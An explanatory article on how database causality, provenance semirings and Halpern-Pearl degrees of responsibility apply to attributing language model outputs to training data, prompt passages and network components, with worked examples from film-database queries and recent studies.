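# Database causality and responsibility as tools for attributing the behaviour of language models

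## The question of what caused an output

Database causality is a branch of database theory that deals with which stored records made a query return a given answer, and how much each record contributed. People who study language models similarly ask which training examples, parts of the network or passages in the prompt led a model to write a given text. Both are problems of attribution, which means assigning an output, wholly or partly, to the inputs, data or components that produced it. Database researchers have exact definitions of cause and theorems on how hard it is to compute with them. How useful these are for language models depends on how closely a trained model resembles a query.

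People usually ask what caused an output when it surprises them. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, by Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, describes a user of the film database IMDB who wants to learn more about Tim Burton and queries the genres of all films by directors named Burton. The query returns Fantasy and Horror, as expected, but also Musical. Ten records contribute to that answer, and 127 contribute to the equally odd answer Music. Tim Burton directed one musical, *Sweeney Todd*, but the query matched on last name alone, so it also found five musicals directed by David Burton or Humphrey Burton.

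An output can be surprising without being wrong. *Trends in Explanations* (Glavic, Meliou and Roy, 2021) repeats an example from earlier work in which a travel agent finds Xi'an on her list of city alerts. The list is correct, but she wants to know which news stories put the city there so that she can direct her promotions better.

A similar question for language models is why their stories so often feature lighthouses and characters called Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%, about 900 times its frequency in contemporary novels. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so they could search it for the source. The names and settings were rare in the roughly 3.89 billion documents of its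 main training set. In the data for the later training that shapes how the model responds to requests, they found 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 contained any of the 11 most typical words. They conclude that the model learned the habit from these few stories. This explanation is promising, but it rests on word counts, because they did not retrain OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared.

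OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar puzzle, investigated with access to the whole training process. From GPT-5.1 on, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. One candidate cause was a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) for a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Another was the reward signal used to train that personality, which favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. A third was the fine-tuning data, which already contained many mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions also increased in samples without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion, so the prompt alone could not explain them. OpenAI concluded that the habit originated with the reward and that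 the other two factors contributed. When several candidate causes can act together or substitute for one another, an informal notion of cause is not enough.

### Queries and language models

A relational database keeps its facts in tables. Each row of a table is a tuple, a single fact such as "director 23488 is Tim Burton". A conjunctive query is a list of conditions that must all hold at once for some choice of values. Cut down to three lines and a yes-or-no answer, the question about Burton looks like this:

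```
Director(d, "Burton")
Directed(d, m)
Genre(m, "Musical")
```

Here *d* stands for a director and *m* for a film. The answer is yes if at least one choice of *d* and *m* turns all three lines into rows of the database. One such choice is director 23488 and film 526338, *Sweeney Todd*.

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. Repeating this step produces sentences. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) group the possible causes of an output into training data, components and input features. Training data are the documents used to set the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Components are parts of the network that an experimenter can alter separately, such as a single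 neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another. Input features are the parts of the prompt, which typically contains the user's question and standing instructions, and often documents retrieved by a search.

Identifying a cause requires defining the outcome. For a database query, the outcome is whether a row is in the answer. A language model usually draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same request can produce a story with a lighthouse one time and a village the next. The outcome may therefore be a yes-or-no property of one text, or a probability.

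### Three items and one outcome

Suppose the film database held just two musicals by directors named Burton: *Sweeney Todd* by Tim and *Candide* by Humphrey. Six rows matter to the three-line query, two from each table. An analyst has no doubts about Tim Burton's own row, nor about the two rows that link directors to films. That leaves three rows in question:

- A, the row that records *Sweeney Todd* as a musical
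- B, the row for the director Humphrey Burton
- C, the row that records *Candide* as a musical

The query returns "yes" (outcome O) if A is present, or if B and C are both present. In symbols, O = A ∨ (B ∧ C).

A, B and C are endogenous items, which means they may be causes and the analyst may remove them. The other three rows are exogenous and are treated as a fixed background. Meliou and colleagues leave this division to the user, who might declare only the directors endogenous if they suspect that table. An intervention deliberately removes or changes one or more candidate causes to see whether the outcome changes. *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) points out that no intervention on an exogenous row is conceivable, so such a row can never be identified as a cause.

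The same pattern occurs in prompts. Suppose a user pastes a company's annual report into a chatbot and asks for the profit margin. Sentence A states the margin, table B gives the profit, and table C gives the revenue. The model can answer from A alone, or from B and C together if it can do the division.

With three items there are eight possible interventions, counting the one that removes nothing:

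| Removed | Left | Does O hold? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, C | yes |
| A | B, C | yes |
| B | A, C | yes |
| C | A, B | yes |
| B, C | A | yes |
| A, B | C | no |
| A, C | B | no |
| A, B, C | nothing | no |

The leave-one-out test removes one candidate cause, keeps everything else, and scores the candidate by the difference. It therefore uses only the rows of this table in which a single item is removed. O holds before and after each of these removals, so A, B and C all score zero, even though O does not hold when all three are removed. The test fails because B and C keep O true when A is removed, and A keeps O true when either B or C is removed.

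Two lists describe the situation better. A minimal support is a set of items that is sufficient for the outcome O and has no proper subset that is also sufficient. Here the minimal supports are {A} and {B, C}. A minimal removal set is a set of items whose removal ends O, when removing any proper subset would not. Here the minimal removal sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Each list determines the other, because ending O requires breaking every minimal support. In this case, that means removing A and at least one of B and C. The set {B, C} is therefore a support but not a removal set, since removing it leaves A, which is sufficient for O.

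This pattern of supports is a known problem in the database literature. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) uses a three-edge graph with exactly these supports to argue that A deserves a higher score than B or C, because A satisfies the query on its own. The usual fix for leave-one-out is to remove some of the backup items first (a contingency set) and then test whether removing the item changes the result. Responsibility gives an item a higher score the fewer other items have to be removed first.

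Backup is common enough in real prompts to matter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched long documents such as financial filings for copies of the facts that benchmark questions depend on. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a full copy of a needed fact somewhere other than the place labelled as the source. An AI model annotated the copies, and two human reviewers who rechecked a sample found some it had missed, so the true share is probably higher. Where a copy existed, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 86% of its correct answers after Yuan and colleagues masked the labelled source, but only 31% after they masked every known copy. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers survived the first mask but not the second. Masking the source did far more damage for facts with no detected copy.

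Yuan and colleagues therefore distinguish masking one region, which tests whether that region is necessary, from masking every copy, which tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test can show which copy the model used. The same problem arises with teams of AI agents. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), leave-one-out fails when every agent has a clone, because removing one agent leaves its clone to cover the same step of the argument.

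### Monotone outcomes and hard computations

O is monotone, meaning that adding more items can never undo it. Every conjunctive query is also monotone, since new rows cannot invalidate a choice of *d* and *m* that already works. The database definition of a cause applies unchanged to all monotone queries. A query with a "not" in it can fail to be monotone. If the user wants a Burton who directed a musical and no horror film, one new row in the genre table can change the answer from yes to no. For such queries, *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026) has to replace minimal supports with other notions, such as sets that also record absent facts.

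Model outputs are not monotone in general. When GPT-5.5 kept producing goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back. If we add such an instruction to the small example as a fourth item, D, then {A} suffices for O but {A, D} does not, and removing D can bring O about. A list of minimal supports therefore no longer determines whether O occurs with other sets of items.

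Even for monotone outcomes there is the matter of size. Trying every subset is easy with three items, but *n* items have 2ⁿ subsets, and for the 127 records behind Music that comes to more than 10³⁸. What one wants to know is whether a shortcut exists, and complexity theory has standard names for the possibilities:

- Polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.
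- NP-hard: at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.
- #P-hard (read "sharp-P-hard"): at least as hard as counting all the solutions of such a problem, where NP is only about whether one exists.

Questions about the causes of query answers occur at all three levels, sometimes for queries that look almost alike.

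### What a query has and a trained model lacks

These results depend largely on three features of databases: the query is short and known, the inputs are discrete and removable, and rerunning the query takes little compute. A trained model has each of these features only in part or not at all. A database theorem therefore applies to a model only to the extent that the model has the features the proof relies on.

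Meliou and colleagues measure difficulty as the database grows and the query stays fixed, which is reasonable when the query has three lines. A minimal support for the Burton query never has more than three rows, one for each line, however large the database gets, so a program can list all the minimal supports in polynomial time. The developer of a language model also has the exact function, in the sense that the parameters are stored in a file and can be run. But nobody can tell from billions of parameters which sets of documents suffice to produce a lighthouse in the output, and nothing limits such a set to three documents, so it might need a thousand stories.

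The inputs are less clear-cut for a language model than for a database. Deleting a row from a table removes one fact, but the facts in separate documents overlap. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw, which dozens of differently worded articles may state. To study the effect, Yu, Wang and colleagues trained models on invented facts, so that they knew which documents carried each one. On one task, a well-known estimation method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. Removing a fact from a prompt is difficult too. In the masking experiment of Yuan and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 53% of its correct answers with every known copy masked. Perhaps the annotation missed some copies, or perhaps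 the model could infer the answer or recall it from its parameters, which masking the prompt does not change. Components are the least like rows. As Zhang and colleagues note, a component may be a neuron, a layer or a whole subnetwork, so the investigator chooses its boundaries. A neuron also can't simply be taken out of a calculation, because some number, even if only zero, has to replace its value.

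A database can quickly evaluate a three-line query again without the suspect row, but the equivalent test for training data is to train the model again. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on estimating the influence of training examples with less computation, includes a check against true leave-one-out effects on GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. The check covered 50 of the 1,024 text sequences in the training set. Since chance in training also shifts the results, each comparison had to run with 50 random seeds, which made 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs. The same test for every document in OLMo 3's main training set would take about 3.89 billion full trainings, before any repeats. Yu and colleagues call verification by retraining "computationally prohibitive" for large models. Testing prompts and components takes much less computation, because dropping a document from the prompt or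 altering a neuron requires only one more run of the finished model, or a batch of runs if the outcome is a probability.

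## Records of derivation, from why-provenance to tracing model text

A database can keep provenance, a record of which inputs went into a result and how the query combined them. Anyone with that record can look up the result's sources without removing rows to see what changes. Such a record would save much computation for a language model, where removing one example may mean a new training run. Databases can produce provenance because a query consists of a few operations whose effect on every row is known. Training also consists of known operations, but they blend the examples together.

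### Lineage and witnesses

Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, worked on databases that store the results of queries over several sources. For a given row of such a result, they wanted to find the set of source rows that produced it, its lineage. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, restate the definition for a query with a single operation, such as filtering a table or joining two. The lineage of an output row *t* is a selection of rows from each input table that meets three conditions:

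1. Applied to the selected rows alone, the operation returns *t* and nothing else.
2. Each selected row, taken with the rows selected from the other tables, still gives a result.
3. No larger selection meets both of these conditions.

For a query with several operations, one works backwards from the answer, finds the lineage at each step and merges the results.

In the film example, the lineage of "yes" contains all six rows: A, B, C and the three background rows. Each row is used in at least one way of reaching the answer, but the list doesn't show that A is enough without B and C. Lineages can also be long, like the 127 records behind Music. The actual causes that Meliou and colleagues define are in general only part of the lineage.

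Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguish the source data that influenced whether a result exists (why-provenance) from the places the query extracted the result from (where-provenance). Why-provenance is built on witnesses, which are sets of rows sufficient for the answer. There can be exponentially many witnesses, since adding irrelevant rows to one gives another. Why-provenance therefore keeps only a "witness basis", with one set for each way of satisfying the query's conditions. With the background rows left out, the basis for the film example is {A} and {B, C}.

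These two sets are also the minimal supports, but a witness basis can contain other sets too. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a query that returns the rows of a table, where the basis for an answer *t* contains only the set {*t*}. Suppose the query also has a redundant condition, that the table must have some row with the same first value as *t*. The answers stay the same, but if another row *t′* shares that value, the basis gains the set {*t*, *t′*}. Buneman, Khanna and Tan proved that equivalent queries have the same minimal supports. Minimal supports therefore depend only on the question and the data, while the rest of the basis also depends on how the query is written.

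For each value in a query's output, where-provenance gives the cells from which the query copied that value. If the film query returned the genre, as the original IMDB query did, the output would be "Musical", and its where-provenance would be the genre cells of rows A and C. Row B, for the director Humphrey Burton, would not appear because nothing in the output comes from it, even though the answer would depend on B if A were missing. Where-provenance also depends on how the programmer writes the query. Cheney and colleagues describe a query that joins a table of travel agencies with a table of tours. Both tables hold the agency's name, and the query can copy it from either one, which changes the where-provenance but not the output.

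### How-provenance as a polynomial

Why-provenance doesn't record how many times the query used each row. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) developed a more detailed record by noticing that researchers in four areas were doing almost the same calculation. Some attached true-or-false conditions to rows that might be missing, and others attached probabilities, numbers of duplicates or sets of contributing rows. In each case they needed one operation for when either of two rows was enough and another for when the query needed both.

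Green and colleagues write these operations as + and ·, and show that the usual laws for rearranging queries hold exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring. This is a set with an addition, a multiplication, a 0 and a 1 that follow the familiar rules of arithmetic: the order of terms doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0. It need not have subtraction or division. The most general annotation of this kind is a polynomial with one variable per row, which Cheney and colleagues call how-provenance.

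To derive it for the film example, let T stand for Tim Burton's row, L₁ for the row linking him to *Sweeney Todd*, and L₂ for the row linking Humphrey Burton to *Candide*. The query succeeds in two ways. One uses T, L₁ and A together, which gives the product T·L₁·A. The other uses B, L₂ and C, which gives B·L₂·C. Since either will do, we add them:

```
T·L₁·A + B·L₂·C
```

T, L₁ and L₂ are exogenous, so they are always present and we can set them to 1. This leaves A + BC.

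The polynomial can now be evaluated in any semiring. In the true/false semiring, + means "or" and · means "and", so A + BC turns back into the formula A ∨ (B ∧ C). In the counting semiring, + and · are ordinary addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and the result is the number of derivations. To delete a row, set its variable to 0 (or false) and leave the others at 1 (or true):

| Deleted | A + BC becomes | True/false | Counting |
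|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 + 1·1 | true | 2 |
| A | 0 + 1·1 | true | 1 |
| B | 1 + 0·1 | true | 1 |
| C | 1 + 1·0 | true | 1 |
| B, C | 1 + 0·0 | true | 1 |
| A, B | 0 + 0·1 | false | 0 |
| A, C | 0 + 1·0 | false | 0 |

The leave-one-out test gives every item a score of zero in the true/false column, but in the counting column, deleting any one item lowers the result from 2 to 1, so counting detects the loss of a backup derivation even when the outcome has not yet changed. It still does not distinguish A from B and C, because each of the three takes part in exactly one derivation.

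Green and colleagues prove that evaluating the polynomial always gives the same result as running the query on the annotated rows. In one of their examples, an answer has the polynomial 2r² + rs, meaning that the query derives it in three ways, two that use row r twice and one that uses r with s. If the table holds five copies of r and one of s, the polynomial gives 2·25 + 5·1 = 55 copies of the answer. Another answer in the example has the polynomial 2s² + rs and the same lineage, r and s. If an analyst stops trusting r and sets it to 0, the first polynomial becomes 0 and the second becomes 2s².

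The main practical benefit of how-provenance is that a program that stores A + BC with the answer can work out the effect of any deletion by arithmetic, without opening the tables. This does not work for insertions, because a new row has no variable in the polynomial and may create derivations that the polynomial does not contain. The theorem also covers only queries without negation.

Cheney and colleagues describe two ways to produce a provenance record. An eager system carries annotations along while the query runs. This takes time and storage, but the record remains usable after the source data are gone. A lazy system reconstructs the provenance on request. It needs no preparation, but it requires the source data, the output and the exact transformation.

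Provenance becomes less informative when a result combines many rows. *Toward Interpretable and Actionable Data Analysis with Explanations and Causality* (Roy, 2022) discusses totals and averages, such as the number of papers that industrial laboratories published at a database conference each year. A list of every paper counted is little help to a user who asks why the number peaked around 2000. A language model's weights combine far more inputs than any such total.

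### Carrying provenance through training

Gradient descent, the standard method of training, repeatedly measures the model's error on a batch of examples and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces it. A model with a single weight *w* is enough to show what this does to provenance. Let it predict *y* as *w* times *x*, start at *w* = 0, and train on two examples, (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂). With squared error and a step size *c*, each step is:

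```
w ← w + c·x₁(y₁ − x₁w) + c·x₂(y₂ − x₂w)
```

Tag the examples with the provenance variables p and q, and write u = c·x₁y₁, v = c·x₂y₂, a = c·x₁² and b = c·x₂². Every product uses its example twice, so the tags appear squared:

```
after step 1:  w = u·p² + v·q²
after step 2:  w = 2u·p² + 2v·q² − au·p⁴ − (av + bu)·p²q² − bv·q⁴
```

After one step, the two examples' contributions are still separate. After two steps, a term with p²q² appears that belongs to both examples jointly, because the correction for each depends on how the other has already changed the weight. More steps add more of these mixed terms. The lineage of the weight is the whole training set, and in a larger model the same is soon true of almost every weight.

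The polynomial still gives the correct result when an example is deleted. Setting q to 0 and p to 1 gives 2u − au, the weight that two steps of training on the first example alone would produce. Unlike in a database query, terms can have negative coefficients, so training is not monotone, and deleting an example can push a prediction up or down.

Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, turned this idea into a method for deleting training examples from linear and logistic regression models. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and logistic regression converts such a sum into a probability using an S-shaped curve. Writing out the polynomial for thousands of training steps would be impractical, so during the original training PrIU saves a more compact record, a matrix for each batch that sums the contributions of its examples. To delete some examples, it subtracts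 their share from each saved matrix and goes through the steps again. If few examples are removed, each step takes less computation than in retraining, because most of the batch is already summed. PrIU-opt, a variant for models with few features, replaces much of the step-by-step calculation with a formula.

The semiring framework for matrices covers only addition and multiplication, so it can't handle the S-shaped curve directly. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the curve with a million short straight segments and prove that the resulting error stays small. They also find that annotated training may not converge even when ordinary training does. They prove that it converges on average if p·p is treated as p, which discards the record of how many times training used each example. Deletion doesn't require that record, because it depends only on whether an example is present.

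Wu and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with between 23,149 and 11 million examples. When they deleted less than 1% of the data, PrIU-opt was up to two orders of magnitude faster than retraining for linear regression and up to about 23 times faster for logistic regression. Even with 20% deleted, the updated models were exactly as accurate on held-out data as retrained ones. An influence function, which estimates the effect of a deletion from the finished model without repeating any steps, was up to ten times faster than PrIU-opt, but its models were much less accurate when many examples were removed at once.

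The gains shrink as the number of features grows. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the speed-up was 2.6 times and the stored matrices raised memory use from 0.79 to 26.59 gigabytes. On RCV1, a text dataset with 47,236 mostly empty features, the method saved only 10% of the time. These times exclude collecting the provenance during the first training run, so the method is mainly useful for trying many deletions.

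The results of Wu and colleagues do not extend to language models. Logistic regression applies one nonlinear function to one number per prediction, and once that function is replaced with a linear approximation, each update is linear in the weights. A neural network has many layers of nonlinear functions, each fed by the one below, so its update would still multiply weights from different layers together. The convergence proofs also rely on a loss function with a single lowest point, which a neural network's loss is not guaranteed to have.

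Keeping records is much easier for the steps before training. Cheney and colleagues name data warehouses, where scripts extract, transform and load records from many sources, as a typical use of provenance, and preparing a training corpus is similar work. For most of the pretraining documents of the open OLMo models, users can still look up the source web page, but these records do not extend through gradient descent.

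### Matching a model's text to its training data

Tools that start from the output can only look for training text that resembles it. Hamilton and Mimno did this manually when they searched OLMo 3's training data for lighthouses, using counts of individual words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates the search for whole phrases. A user of an OLMo model can click on a highlighted phrase in a response and see training documents that contain it word for word. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the system searches the 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

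It works in five steps:

1. Find every span of the response that occurs verbatim in the training data and does not lie within a longer such span. Spans may not begin or end in the middle of a word, or run past a full stop or line break.
2. Keep the most distinctive spans. Multiplying the overall frequencies of a span's tokens gives a low score to long spans and rare words, and the system keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens of the response.
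3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the response.

The first step is the hard one because a naive program would have to scan trillions of tokens for every possible span. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can find a phrase in this list in about 40 steps, much as one finds a word in a dictionary. To find the longest match that begins at a given token, Liu and colleagues look up the entire response from that token onward. The corpus almost certainly does not contain that text, but one of the two entries next to where it would belong in the list begins with the longest match. Each token therefore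 needs only one lookup, and the lookups can run in parallel. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds.

Liu and colleagues show several uses. The model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and a user can check the claim by opening the pages that contain the same words. In a story in the style of Tolkien, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct solution to a competition problem, a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten also appeared in the data for the final stage of training. This match is consistent with the model having memorised the line, but also with it having learned the calculation from thousands of others and produced the same characters.

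Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the response, or as citations that support it. They expect documents with overlapping text to be influential more often than others, but they call this a heuristic and did not test it by removing documents. They measured relevance instead, using GPT-4o, which judged 63.3% of the top-ranked documents to be on the topic of the conversation. A document can be on topic and state the right fact even if removing it would not change the answer.

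OLMoTrace and where-provenance both point from a piece of output to places in the source, but OLMoTrace looks for matching text, while where-provenance tracks copying. In the film database, where-provenance traces the word "Musical" to the genre cells of A and C, because the query copied it from there. A text matcher that has only the tables and the output would return every row with the genre Musical, including those for films by directors who are not called Burton, because it could not distinguish the cells the query copied from others that hold the same word. In a database, the text of the query determines which cells were copied. A language model does not look anything up in its training data as it writes, so there may be no copying to record.

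Text matching can also miss sources that affected the response. A document that states a fact in different words, like many of the articles on Marie Curie's birthplace, shares no long span with the response. Row B is an extreme case because it contributes to the answer but shares no text with it.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to the moral judgments of OLMo-2-32B in several languages. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision's small share may reflect its length, since a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, and a filter that favours long and unusual spans will seldom keep a short one. The split is therefore weak evidence that the model copies its reasoning but not its decisions. Overall overlap was low, so the responses did not consist largely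 of reproduced training text in any language.

### Near matches and counts

Later systems relax the requirement of identical wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens for phrases similar to a query, allowing for substituted, added or missing words. A phrase can have an enormous number of variants, so the program builds them one word at a time and immediately drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. It completed 95% of searches in less than 0.28 seconds. Yoneda and colleagues used it to find test questions in training data that exact search had missed. The user still has to choose the phrase, so the tool is better suited to investigating a corpus than to tracing a response.

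The problem is different for program code, because a model can reproduce a function and change only its variable names. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, first use a neural network to pick the 100 most similar snippets in a collection, then rank these with Winnowing, an established plagiarism detection method that compares short sequences of characters. They tested the system on 100,000 snippets with some names replaced at random. It did about as well as Winnowing alone, which has to search the whole collection, for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more.

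The fragments in this test came from the collection itself, so Gurioli and colleagues knew the right source for each. The test therefore measures how well the system finds a known original, but not how often a model's code has a single original. They also state that a similarity found by their system does not establish memorisation. They left out looser resemblances, such as code with added or changed statements, because such a fragment may generalise over many sources and so have no unique source to find.

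Counting how often each token follows a given context in the training data is a way to check how much of a model's behaviour the text of its corpus could explain. A model that could represent any function would minimise its training loss by predicting exactly these frequencies. It would then amount to a database query that returns a ratio of two counts, with every occurrence of the context in its lineage. Deleting a document would only require correcting the counts. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace, can serve as a language model of roughly this kind. When the corpus doesn't contain the whole context, infini-gram uses the longest part that the corpus does contain.

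Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, used such counts to test Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so Izzo sampled equal numbers of contexts from groups of different length and frequency. On 20% of the sample, the probability that the model gave to any set of possible next tokens differed by at most 0.0056 from the probability based on the counts. Agreement generally improved with larger models and longer training, but the two probabilities still differed widely on many contexts.

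Some of the disagreement is due to chance. Izzo compared models trained on the same corpus with different starting weights and orders of examples. At 70 million parameters, two such models differed more from each other, on average, than from the counts. No record of the data alone could fully explain the output of models like these. The larger models in the comparison were closer to each other than to the counts, so they were learning something stable that simple counting does not capture. Even in contexts where a model and the counts agree, one would have to retrain the model to find out whether its prediction still follows the counts after a document is removed.

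## Causes, contingencies and degrees of responsibility

A provenance record lists the items that took part in producing a result, but a claim about causes also depends on what would have happened without them. Lawyers check this with the "but-for" test, under which a car's faulty brakes caused an accident if it would not have happened but for them. The leave-one-out test is a but-for test on data, and it gave A, B and C each a score of zero in the three-item example.

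*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two well-known cases that defeat the but-for test. In the first, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning strikes a tree, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. This is overdetermination, in which an outcome has several sufficient causes and so does not depend on any single one. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. This is preemption, in which one process produces the outcome and cuts off another that would have produced it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, yet neither throw passes the but-for test.

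### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that deals with both cases. They called it actual causality because it concerns particular events, such as this fire, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer".

The definition is relative to a causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous variables, and each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from the others. For the fire, the equation is F = L ∨ M, where L stands for lightning and M for the match. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recomputing whatever depends on it. The equations work in one direction only, so putting out the fire does not undo the lightning.

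An event X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, a setting of some other variables, under which the outcome depends on X.
3. X has no superfluous parts. Otherwise, dropping a match and sneezing would also be a cause of the fire.

Without the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same argument.

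Without a restriction, the second condition would also count Billy's throw as a cause, because the bottle's breaking would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl add two variables to the model, one for each rock hitting the bottle. They then require that the outcome still occurs under the contingency with X in place, even if one resets any of the variables between X and the outcome to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because his rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle stays whole. Suzy's throw meets the requirement because her rock did hit the bottle.

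A later counterexample has the same formula as the three-item example. One man loads a gun for a second man, who does not fire it. A third man loads and fires his own gun, and the prisoner dies. A is the third man's shot, B is the loading of the first gun, and C is the second man's shot, which never happens. Under the original definition, B is a cause of the death because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 update rules this out by requiring that, with the first gun loaded, the prisoner still dies under the whole contingency and under every part of it. B fails this test because the prisoner lives if the only change is that the third man does not fire.

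Halpern's 2015 version is simpler and stricter, because a contingency can only freeze variables at their actual values. Suzy's throw is a cause because, with "Billy's rock hits" frozen at "no", the bottle survives if she doesn't throw. No choice of frozen variables makes Billy's throw matter. In the forest example, the match did fall, so a contingency can no longer remove it. The cause of the fire is now the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of a cause. Halpern sees some merit in this, because it distinguishes this case from one where the fire needs both, and each is therefore a separate cause. He also proves that every part of a cause under the new definition is a cause under the two older ones.

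For the three-item example, the 2015 definition gives two causes, {A, B} and {A, C}. These are the minimal removal sets, because there is nothing useful to freeze between the items and the outcome. Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and he judges definitions by how they handle examples.

### Degrees of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter is a cause of the victory under the original definition, just as each of the six winning voters is in a 6–5 result. To distinguish these cases, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines the degree of responsibility of X as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on X. At 6–5, no other vote has to change, so each winning voter has responsibility 1. At 11–0, five other voters must first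 switch sides, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

A low responsibility score therefore indicates redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score to measure fault tolerance. If each of three states of a system satisfies a requirement on its own, each has responsibility 1/3, and the system still meets the requirement if any two fail.

The degree of responsibility depends on which variables the model includes. Without variables for the rocks hitting the bottle, Suzy and Billy each have responsibility 1/2. With these variables, Billy's falls to 0. Suzy's rises to 1, because keeping "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value does not count as a change. Chockler and Halpern note that this contingency is strange, because Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw misses for no reason. If the modeller forbids it, Suzy's responsibility returns to 1/2 and Billy's stays at 0. Chockler and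 Halpern also define blame, which averages responsibility over the situations an agent thinks possible.

### Causes of answers and missing answers

Meliou and colleagues adapted these ideas to databases. Their variables are rows, which are either present or absent, and the contingencies for an existing answer consist only of deletions. An endogenous row *t* is a counterfactual cause of an answer if deleting it alone makes the answer disappear. It is an actual cause if there is a contingency set, a set Γ of other endogenous rows, such that the answer survives the deletion of Γ but not the deletion of Γ and *t* together. Every counterfactual cause is also an actual cause, with an empty Γ. The responsibility of an actual cause is

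```
responsibility(t) = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency set for t)
```

and that of any other row is 0.

The main example is the answer Musical to the full IMDB query, with the rows for directors and films treated as endogenous. The answer derives from Tim Burton's *Sweeney Todd*, two musicals by David Burton (*Let's Fall in Love* and *The Melody Lingers On*) and three by Humphrey Burton (*Candide*, *Flight* and *Manon Lescaut*).

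| Row | A smallest contingency set | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| *Sweeney Todd* | David Burton, Humphrey Burton | 1/3 |
| Tim Burton | David Burton, Humphrey Burton | 1/3 |
| Humphrey Burton | Tim Burton, David Burton | 1/3 |
| *Let's Fall in Love* | Tim Burton, Humphrey Burton, *The Melody Lingers On* | 1/4 |
| *Manon Lescaut* | Tim Burton, David Burton, *Candide*, *Flight* | 1/5 |

Deleting the other two directors disables all five of their films, which makes the answer depend on *Sweeney Todd*. For *Manon Lescaut*, deleting its director, Humphrey Burton, would disable that film too, so his other two films have to be deleted individually.

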